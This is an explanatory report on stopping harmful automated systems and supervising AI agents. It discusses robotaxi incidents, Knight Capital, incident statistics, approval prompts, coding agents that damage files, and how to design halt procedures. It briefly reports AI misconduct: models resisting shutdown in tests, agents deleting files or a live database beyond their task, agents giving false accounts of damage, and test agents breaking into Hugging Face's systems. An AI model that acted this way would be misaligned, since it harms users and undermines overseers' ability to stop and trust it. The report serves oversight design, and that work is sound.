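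Even a stationary train may not be in a safe state. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes alone were too weak to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

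The firefighters had removed one hazard and unknowingly switched off the protection against another. So anyone judging whether a halted system is safe should ask what has to keep working for it to stay safe, and for how long.

### Robotaxis that moved and robotaxis that stayed

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable stop that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term is misleading, because such a stop reduces the risk of a crash but isn't necessarily the least risky option.

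On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of her.

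The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. At 5.8 seconds, the software detected a slipping wheel and triggered what Cruise's investigators called an "immediate stop". This mode actually slowed the car gradually, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without the slipping wheel, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

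Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because people had criticised its earlier cars for blocking traffic. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and that nobody move it until they know where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that keeps them stationary in similar cases, as Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

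Cruise's response also went wrong. Staff didn't follow the company's response playbook because it was "too manually intensive". Cruise first labelled the crash minor, and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

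Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis caused harm by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many asked at once that requests backed up and cars waited in the road.

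In a made-up example, cars send 50 requests a minute and staff can answer 60, so hardly any car waits for long. If the requests double to 100 a minute, 1,200 are waiting after half an hour, and a new one will wait 20 minutes. Remote help that works well when one car needs it can therefore fail when the same event makes the whole fleet need it. A car also needs a connection to ask for help, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage hit mobile networks too.

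More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. That figure may count stops rather than cars, since ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stall several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo later declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

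Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that a stop in a live traffic lane should not count as a minimal risk condition if a human driver would not have stopped there (Smith, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. Waymo eventually halted the service in stages. It told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Its co-chief executive was in contact with the mayor during the outage (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*), but the company describes the pause as its own decision.

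Whether a self-driving car should pull over or stay put depends on the situation. After a collision, it should probably stay still until someone has checked around and under it. If a traffic light is out and there has been no collision, the car should get out of the lane. In both cases, the designers have to choose what the car does if nobody answers its request for help, because the event that prompts the request may also keep help from coming.

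### What a halt procedure for software must contain

Software can leave orders, messages and payments behind when it stops. This happened to Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in an order against the firm the following year.

Knight had installed new code on its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders because it did not register that customers' requests had already been filled. The router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

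Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers as well and made things worse.

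EU rules on algorithmic trading have required firms to have a "kill functionality" since January 2018. The rules address many of the problems Knight had, although they did not cover the firm.

| | Knight in 2012 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Technologists, with no written procedure for such an incident | Compliance staff must have access to the kill function, or direct contact at all times with someone who does |
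| What to cancel | Staff could not quickly find which orders were faulty or where they came from | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, on any or all trading venues |
| What to keep running | Staff removed working code and left the faulty function in place | The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disorderly trading, and have another way to manage open orders and positions |
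| What to preserve | Staff changed the servers while they were still looking for the cause | The firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client; high-frequency traders must keep order records for five years |

The kill function alone would not have saved Knight. It cancels orders that have not yet traded, and many of Knight's traded almost immediately. The firm also needed to block new orders. The EU rules cover this separately by limiting how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped the router long before anyone understood the fault.

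Stopping the system could not have undone the trades, which left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. If Knight had shut down all its systems, nobody could have managed the risk from those positions. A benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale. When it halts a faulty fraud model, it should hold back any unsent refusal letters, but it must keep the payment system running.

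### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how AI systems come to a stop in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 separately. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules fixed in advance and decided the hard cases personally. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

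In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

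Only 13 per cent of stops were of the kind that the term "kill switch" suggests, and most of the others depended on someone deciding to act.

For cases in which nothing stopped the system, Perez asked whether a stop had been possible. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed to carry it out was missing. Perez calls this gap technical if someone would first have had to build the means to stop the system, and legal or institutional if the means existed but nobody had the authority or duty to use them. American courts' use of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, illustrates a legal gap. A court could have stopped using the scores at any time, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending them.

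| Incidents with a missing piece | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All harms | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Agentic systems only, any harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The differences between the rows are more useful than the total. A deployer of office software can probably switch it off already, and mainly needs to decide who should do so and when. For a vehicle or a robot, someone may first have to build a stop mechanism that works in time. The table is less useful for software agents, because only 6 of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involved them, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots.

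The coding is uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. The correction lowers the score sharply when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5 of them, which suggests that the models sometimes made the same mistake.

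A stop is also hard to distinguish from a later reaction. Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, because the harm was already over. Arguably, the harm in Tempe was also over when Uber suspended testing.

The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how Perez coded harm from AI-made content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez counted it as a legal gap, even though there is no reliable way to screen such content in advance. If 190 of the 506 legal gaps were technical instead, the two kinds would be equally common overall. The models' codes for this split were never compared, so Perez has no measure of how often they agreed. The low legal share for physical harm doesn't depend on the deepfake rule in the same way, but it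 is based on only 64 incidents. In 18 of the 51 technical gaps among these, the harm came from a conversation with a chatbot, such as harmful medical advice.

The database is also a poor sample of AI failures. It contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, and halts that prevent harm rarely make the news. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes harms that became public, most of which were not interrupted. It is not the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system will fail.

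### A halt procedure in order

A deployer can write its halt procedure before it needs one. The table sets out procedures for a benefits office that uses a fraud model and for a robotaxi company.

| Step | Fraud model | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Twelve confirmed errors in 100 outputs, or one error that casts doubt on the rest | Any injury, or a queue for remote help longer than a set limit |
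| Person | A named manager on duty, with a deputy; any officer can call for a halt | The shift lead in the control room, without waiting for an executive |
| Action | Stop new flags, block scheduled restarts and hold unsent refusals | Keep a car that has hit someone still; move the others out of traffic in stages |
| Fallback service | Officers check a sample of claims by hand | Other transport for passengers, and crews to retrieve cars |
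| Records | The model version, its inputs and outputs, and who did what and when | Video, sensor data, software version and messages with remote staff |
| Restart | A confirmed repair, a test on fresh cases and a signature from someone outside the team | The same, plus the regulator's consent if it suspended the permit |

The trigger for a halt has to be something staff can observe before they know the cause. Knight's technologists spent 45 minutes looking for an explanation, when the flood of unexplained orders was reason enough to stop. A manager can always restart a system that turns out to be healthy. The deployer should estimate the effects of an unnecessary halt in advance, including the effects on people who depend on the service.

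Providing the fallback service is often the most expensive part of a halt. In the earlier example, the model flagged 650 of 10,000 claims and caught 160 of the 200 fraudulent ones. If officers checked 650 claims at random, they would find only about 13 of the fraudulent ones. Checking all 10,000 would take about 15 times as many staff hours. The office therefore has to decide in advance how much fraud, or how much delay for honest claimants, it will accept during a halt. It must also reopen the refusals it made while the model was faulty, since halting the model does not correct them.

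Staff should copy the records before they repair anything. Koopman found no mention of a methodical plan at Cruise for preserving evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs. But saving evidence should not delay the stop when people are in danger.

None of the forty AI law instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a system's return to service or on what evidence. Aviation has a better model. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing and set no date for the type's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

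A benefits office can set a similar condition with numbers. Suppose the fault had raised the model's error rate from 5 to 12 per cent. After the repair, the office runs the model on 100 new claims without acting on the results, and restarts it if no more than 5 outputs are wrong. A model that still had the fault would pass this test about 1.5 per cent of the time, but a properly repaired one would fail it almost 40 per cent of the time. With 400 claims and a limit of 32 errors, either mistake would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

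## Approving and stopping software agents

An AI *agent* pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. Stopping one is more complicated than switching off a benefits office's fraud model, which produces no more flags once it is off. By the time someone decides to stop an agent, it may have sent emails, started other programs and passed part of its work to other agents. Agents are also hard to supervise while they run, because one task can take hundreds of steps, nearly all of them harmless.

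### How an agent acts

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a *harness*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together in agents that write software. The user sets a task and the harness sends it to the model. The model replies with a proposed step, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the step, often with all the user's permissions, and sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step.

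Suppose an office worker asks an agent to remove duplicate files from a shared drive and email the people who own them. The model proposes a command that would delete forty files, but it can't run the command itself. The harness runs it from the worker's account, so the file server's records will show that the worker deleted the files.

A person can step in at six points:

| Where | What the person can do | What this does not reach |
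|---|---|---|
| The plan | Reject or change it before work starts | Steps that depart from the plan |
| The single action | Refuse one command | Other steps towards the same aim |
| The permissions | Limit the folders, accounts and websites the harness can use | Harm within those limits |
| The running process | Interrupt or end it | Finished actions, and work the agent has passed on |
| The accounts | Cancel passwords and access keys | Data the agent has already copied or sent |
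| The computing service | Shut down the machine the agent runs on | Agents on other machines, and effects on other people's systems |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked users to approve actions as the agent ran, and 14 let users write rules for the agent.

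In many products, written rules are plain-language instructions to the model, so they work only if the model follows them. In 56 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the harness had removed the instruction from the text the model was working from when it shortened the record of a long session.

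Limits on permissions are stronger, since the computer can enforce them whatever the model proposes, but they are difficult to set. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent change live systems during a development task. Limits that are too tight also cause problems, because people switch them off. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

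### Four ways to supervise an agent

A person who approves an agent's actions or plans is "in the loop", because the agent waits for an answer, while a person who watches and may interrupt is "on the loop". The two arrangements also give the person different information.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The exact command, just before it runs | What the command will change |
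| Approve a plan | The aim and the order of work | The exact commands, and later departures from the plan |
| Approve only risky or irreversible actions | A few commands that a filter has picked out | Everything the filter let through |
| Watch and interrupt | Commands and results as they happen | Any warning before a harmful step |

Approving each action is less thorough than it sounds, because a user can tell little about a command's effects from reading it. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever code is in setup.py, which the approval prompt doesn't show.

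A plan is easier to judge. An office worker who reads "delete the duplicates, then email the owners" may notice that the agent should email the owners first. But the worker can't tell from the plan that the agent will treat two versions of a contract as duplicates.

Approving only irreversible actions would cut the number of prompts sharply. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is typical, a person would see about 8 prompts in every 1,000 actions. But the figure depends on Claude's judgement, and some irreversible actions look harmless. For example, reading a password file changes nothing on the computer, but the agent's exposure to the passwords can't be undone.

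Users can also filter actions without a model, by sorting them in advance into those the agent may always take, those it must ask about and those it may never take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People who wrote such rules saw fewer prompts about *overreach*, meaning actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of them. They blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when prompted.

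Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts, since people who had chosen "never" for an action got no prompt about it. But the choices about private data suggest a simpler problem, which is that most people put off a decision that was easy to make in advance and then had to make it in the middle of other work. No task in this experiment required private data, so "never" would have blocked every unwanted use of it without hindering any task. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask".

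Watching an agent works better for catching slow mistakes than fast ones. A user who sees an agent start to rewrite the wrong part of a program can interrupt it and lose a few minutes' work. But an agent can delete forty files in less than a second, before the user can notice, understand and take over. Long runs also strain the user's attention. In early 2026, half of the runs that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made without stopping lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

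In practice, people mix these arrangements. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. About 69 per cent of those surveyed said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52 per cent said they check the result at the end and 51 per cent said they set limits beforehand. Forty per cent also said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring.

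### How people answer approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, this figure alone doesn't show whether users are checking. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. These rejections show that users read the plans, but not how well they spot danger, since someone can reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design.

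Anthropic had a research firm test whether people approving a software agent's commands would refuse a dangerous one. The firm hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

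The testers had none of their own files at stake, and people may take more care with their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the people who reach fifty prompts could be those who click through them quickly. Even so, the catch rate was low from the start, before anyone had time to tire.

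People describe their own behaviour more favourably. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These were volunteers reporting on themselves, so the true figures are probably worse. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another described reading none of them when they had three hours to deliver something.

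They pay more attention to some requests than others, which is a good sign. Seventy-seven per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain administrator rights, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. More than half said they would never grant access to sensitive data or full control of the machine. Prompts are the wrong way to enforce boundaries this firm, because the user can set a fixed limit once instead of having to be alert whenever a request appears.

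Even a careful refusal can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A person who clicks "deny" may mean "don't run this command" or "don't try to do this at all". Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify which they mean.

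### Whether fewer prompts would be safer

If each prompt makes people less attentive to the next, extra prompts may eventually let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation and did not measure any human reviewers. In one version, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20 per cent.

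Turan simulated a reviewer whose attention falls with every prompt, using 125 sample actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Of the dangerous actions, 57 per cent got through when the reviewer saw all 125, and 42 per cent got through when a filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64 per cent. The benefit of fewer prompts follows from the assumption about attention, so a deployer can't use the simulation to work out how many prompts are too many.

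Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how good a filter has to be. Suppose people catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands when they see few prompts and 5 per cent when they see many. A filter that shows them only a few then does better than showing everything if

share of dangerous commands it picks out × 17% > 5%,

which means it has to pick out more than about 29 per cent of them. That is a low bar. But with a perfect filter, people would still approve 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts helps, but it doesn't turn a click on "approve" into a strong safeguard.

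### What experienced users do instead

As users gain experience, many stop approving each action manually, and interruptions become more frequent. In Anthropic's measurements from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

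Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions is to be expected, because users who have turned off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a step and can only interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from other users at the start.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. The other common reasons were that the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. These users were mostly steering the work, and the figures don't show that they would have caught a dangerous command. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into categories.

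The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As with any handover, stopping helps only when the model detects that something is unclear.

### 290 reports of file damage

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers then traced the causes, allowing more than one per report.

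| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The harness, for example a filter that judged a command by its wording | 218 |
| The model, for example by deleting files when asked to rename them | 168 |
| User review | 105 |
| – the user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| – the prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

The last two rows add up to 111 because six of the 105 reports involved both. In most of the 105, nobody reviewed the action at all, but it would be unfair to call these users careless. Zhong and colleagues explain that users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Reading the prompts might not have prevented the damage either, since most people in Anthropic's test approved a plainly dangerous command.

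The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Most of the reports came from pages where users report software faults, and people who post there tend to blame the software. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, and the researchers then checked its labels.

In 40 per cent of the cases where the outcome was known, the owner couldn't fully recover what was lost. The damage was easy to repair in another 31 per cent and took substantial effort to repair in the rest. In 42 per cent of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

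Zhong and colleagues propose moving the user's review to after the agent has acted, when the user can see what changed. Their system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It asks for permission beforehand only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive. The office worker would see a list of the forty deleted files and could reject the deletion before it affected the shared drive.

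In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes were still pending the user's decision. Agents completed 112 routine tasks as reliably as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. A user could still accept a long list of changes without reading it, but would face that decision once, with the results on screen, instead of hundreds of times. The method works only for files, so it can't take back an email that has been sent.

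### Twice the code, no more reverts

Software companies already review most agents' work after the agent has finished. A developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and colleagues check it before it joins the main version. If colleagues check these changes as poorly as people seem to check approval prompts, more faulty ones should get through as agents produce more changes.

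*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the number of pull requests per developer had roughly doubled. The share later *reverted*, or undone, stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes.

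Over the same period, the number of pull requests each human reviewer handled roughly doubled, and approvals without comment became more common. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did.

This is evidence against the idea that less thorough human review would quickly fill the company's software with visible faults. It doesn't show that the reviewers were catching errors, or that the company could do without them. Automated review may have caught what people missed, or the tools may have improved enough to make up for the reduced human attention. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have had to plant known errors or remove human review from a random share of changes.

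Revert counts also include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reverting the change. A security hole that nobody has found looks the same in these records as sound code. If the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays constant, the number of reverts doubles too. Developers who once reverted 2 of every 100 changes would now revert 4 of every 200, and someone has to find all 4.

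The company had unusually good conditions for using AI, and its developers chose when to start, so other firms may do worse. Review has also become thinner elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent on other changes. Some of the fall on AI-assisted changes may have come from the changes getting longer rather than from reviewers paying less attention.

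The result also depends on being able to undo a change. A company can revert faulty code in minutes if it notices the fault in time. It can't restore a customer's only copy of a document after an agent deletes it, so the flat revert rate doesn't justify dropping approval for actions like that.

### Stopping an agent, step by step

Suppose the office worker's agent has started to delete original files along with the duplicates. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into the chat is only another instruction to the model. The office needs steps that work whatever the model does next:

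1. End the process. The worker presses the stop button, or an administrator ends the program. Closing the window may not be enough if the agent runs on a server. The administrator also has to end any helper agents it has started and, as with the fraud model, block automatic restarts. If nobody in the office can reach the process, the computing service can shut down the machine.
2. Revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords, access keys and open logins it has used. Another copy of the agent, or a program it started, could otherwise go on using them. If the agent was working from the worker's own account, this locks the worker out as well, which is a good reason to give each agent an account of its own.
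3. Cancel queued and delegated tasks. Emails may be waiting to go out, and other agents may be working on jobs this one gave them. Ending the first process doesn't cancel any of these.
4. Check outside systems. The office should look at the records of the file server and the mail service, and not rely on the agent's summary. In 68 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11 per cent it gave a false account.
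5. Undo what is still reversible. The office restores files from backup and writes to anyone who received a wrong email. If the agent has exposed a password, restoring the file won't help, and the office has to replace the password.

The first two steps are urgent, and two people can do them at the same time. Someone should copy the records before the fifth step, as in any halt. If the office didn't make a backup before the agent started, there may be nothing to restore in the fifth step.

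### Who may order the stop

An office worker can end a process on an office computer, but control over a larger agent is usually divided among several parties. The user can end the session, the employer can cancel the accounts, the model's provider can cut off access to the model, and the computing service can shut down the machine. Each may not be able to do what the others can, and Perez points out that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. A deployer therefore needs a list of who controls what, with contacts who can be reached at night.

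Each of those contacts has to know that a request to stop is genuine. Otherwise, a stranger could disrupt a company's business by halting its agents with an email. The agent shouldn't take orders to stop or resume from the emails and web pages it reads. Those orders should come through a control page that requires a login and records who used it. If an order comes by phone, the person who receives it can call back on a number already on file.

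Checking takes time, so the amount of checking before a step should depend on how hard the step is to reverse. If an agent is deleting 40 files a minute and the check takes ten minutes, the office loses another 400 files while it waits. An unnecessary pause does little harm, so anyone on the team should be able to pause the agent at once, and the manager can check afterwards whether the pause was justified. A named person should have to approve cancelling accounts, clearing the queue or restarting the agent, because these steps can disrupt other work or renew the danger.

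### Who stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face

The division of control caused trouble in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company itself detected the intrusion, with the help of AI software that sorts through security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that staff closed the weakness, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials involved. They knew an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose it was or which model it used.

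OpenAI had been running the agents in an internal test of its models. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff investigated unusual activity on the company's systems after a security alert on 19 July, and began to stop the test runs. They linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after the public disclosure, and announced the link the next day. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure.

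Hugging Face could do only part of the stop sequence. It revoked its own credentials and cleaned its own machines, but it couldn't end processes on computers it didn't own, and it didn't know whom to ask. Only OpenAI could end the agents inside its network, and it didn't yet know that it needed to. They remained active until 19 July.

Both companies had to notice the problem separately because neither could quickly trace the agents' actions to their owner. A company that runs agents can trace their actions faster if it records which agents are running, which accounts they use and which outside systems they contact, and checks that record when another company reports an intrusion. The intruder had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so the company changed its alerts, and a serious signal now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

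## Testing whether an overseer can intervene

A company can find out whether a serious alert reaches someone on a Sunday by triggering one on a Sunday. A deployer can test most of an overseer's job this way, but it may be tempted to fill in a checklist instead. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor can tick "there is a stop button" in a minute without checking that the button stops the system. An auditor learns much more by watching overseers deal with real errors, but this costs more, requires someone who can run experiments, and may produce results that don't hold in another office.

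Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. The easier checks should come first, because there is little point in measuring how well people spot errors if they aren't allowed to override the system.

### Four things to check first

In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need a means of intervening, the information to judge an output, real freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people affected. An auditor can check much of this in a day or two by asking for evidence and not just the policy document:

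1. *Authority without penalty.* Ask for the last twenty overrides and find out what happened to the people who made them. The EDPS warns that staff may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right.
2. *Time per case.* Divide the working day by the number of cases.
3. *Independent evidence.* Take ten past cases, hide the system's output and ask an experienced colleague to decide them from what is left in the file. If the colleague can't, the overseer probably can't check the output either.
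4. *A working stop control.* Use it, first on a test copy and then on the live system at a quiet hour, and confirm that no new outputs appear.

Expertise doesn't make up for a lack of authority. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

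The template that Gaube and colleagues developed at Dagstuhl helps a deployer find gaps of this kind on paper. The deployer describes the task, the system and its users, then records who monitors the system, which signals they get, how often they look, how they decide and what they can do. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The researchers didn't measure whether the template helped anyone catch more errors.

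### The workload sum

An overseer who reviews 400 cases in a 7-hour day without breaks has an average of 63 seconds for each case. If 40 of the cases need six minutes each, they take four hours, which leaves 30 seconds for each of the other 360.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from how long a careful review takes. Suppose the deployer times some careful reviews and finds that they take five minutes each. Then 400 cases need 2,000 minutes of work, and one person has 420, so the office needs five people. If it has only one, that person can review 84 cases properly, and the office should choose which 84 instead of claiming that someone reviews all 400.

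People don't always decide on their own to check only some of an AI's outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops collected participants' experiences but didn't measure how many errors they caught, so they don't show which approach finds more.

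### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag at unpredictable moments. The screener responds as usual and learns immediately whether they caught it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes reports that give each screener's hit rate, the number of inserted threats shown and the rate of alarms on other images. The hit rate corresponds to an overseer's catch rate, and the rate of other alarms roughly to the wrong-override rate. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to the machine.

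The method depends on the false threats looking real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some look artificial, which could make the tests less effective. Screeners rated a sample of these images and found visible artefacts or unrealistic scenarios in 34 per cent. A screener who notices badly pasted edges may be good at spotting test images without being any better at spotting real bombs.

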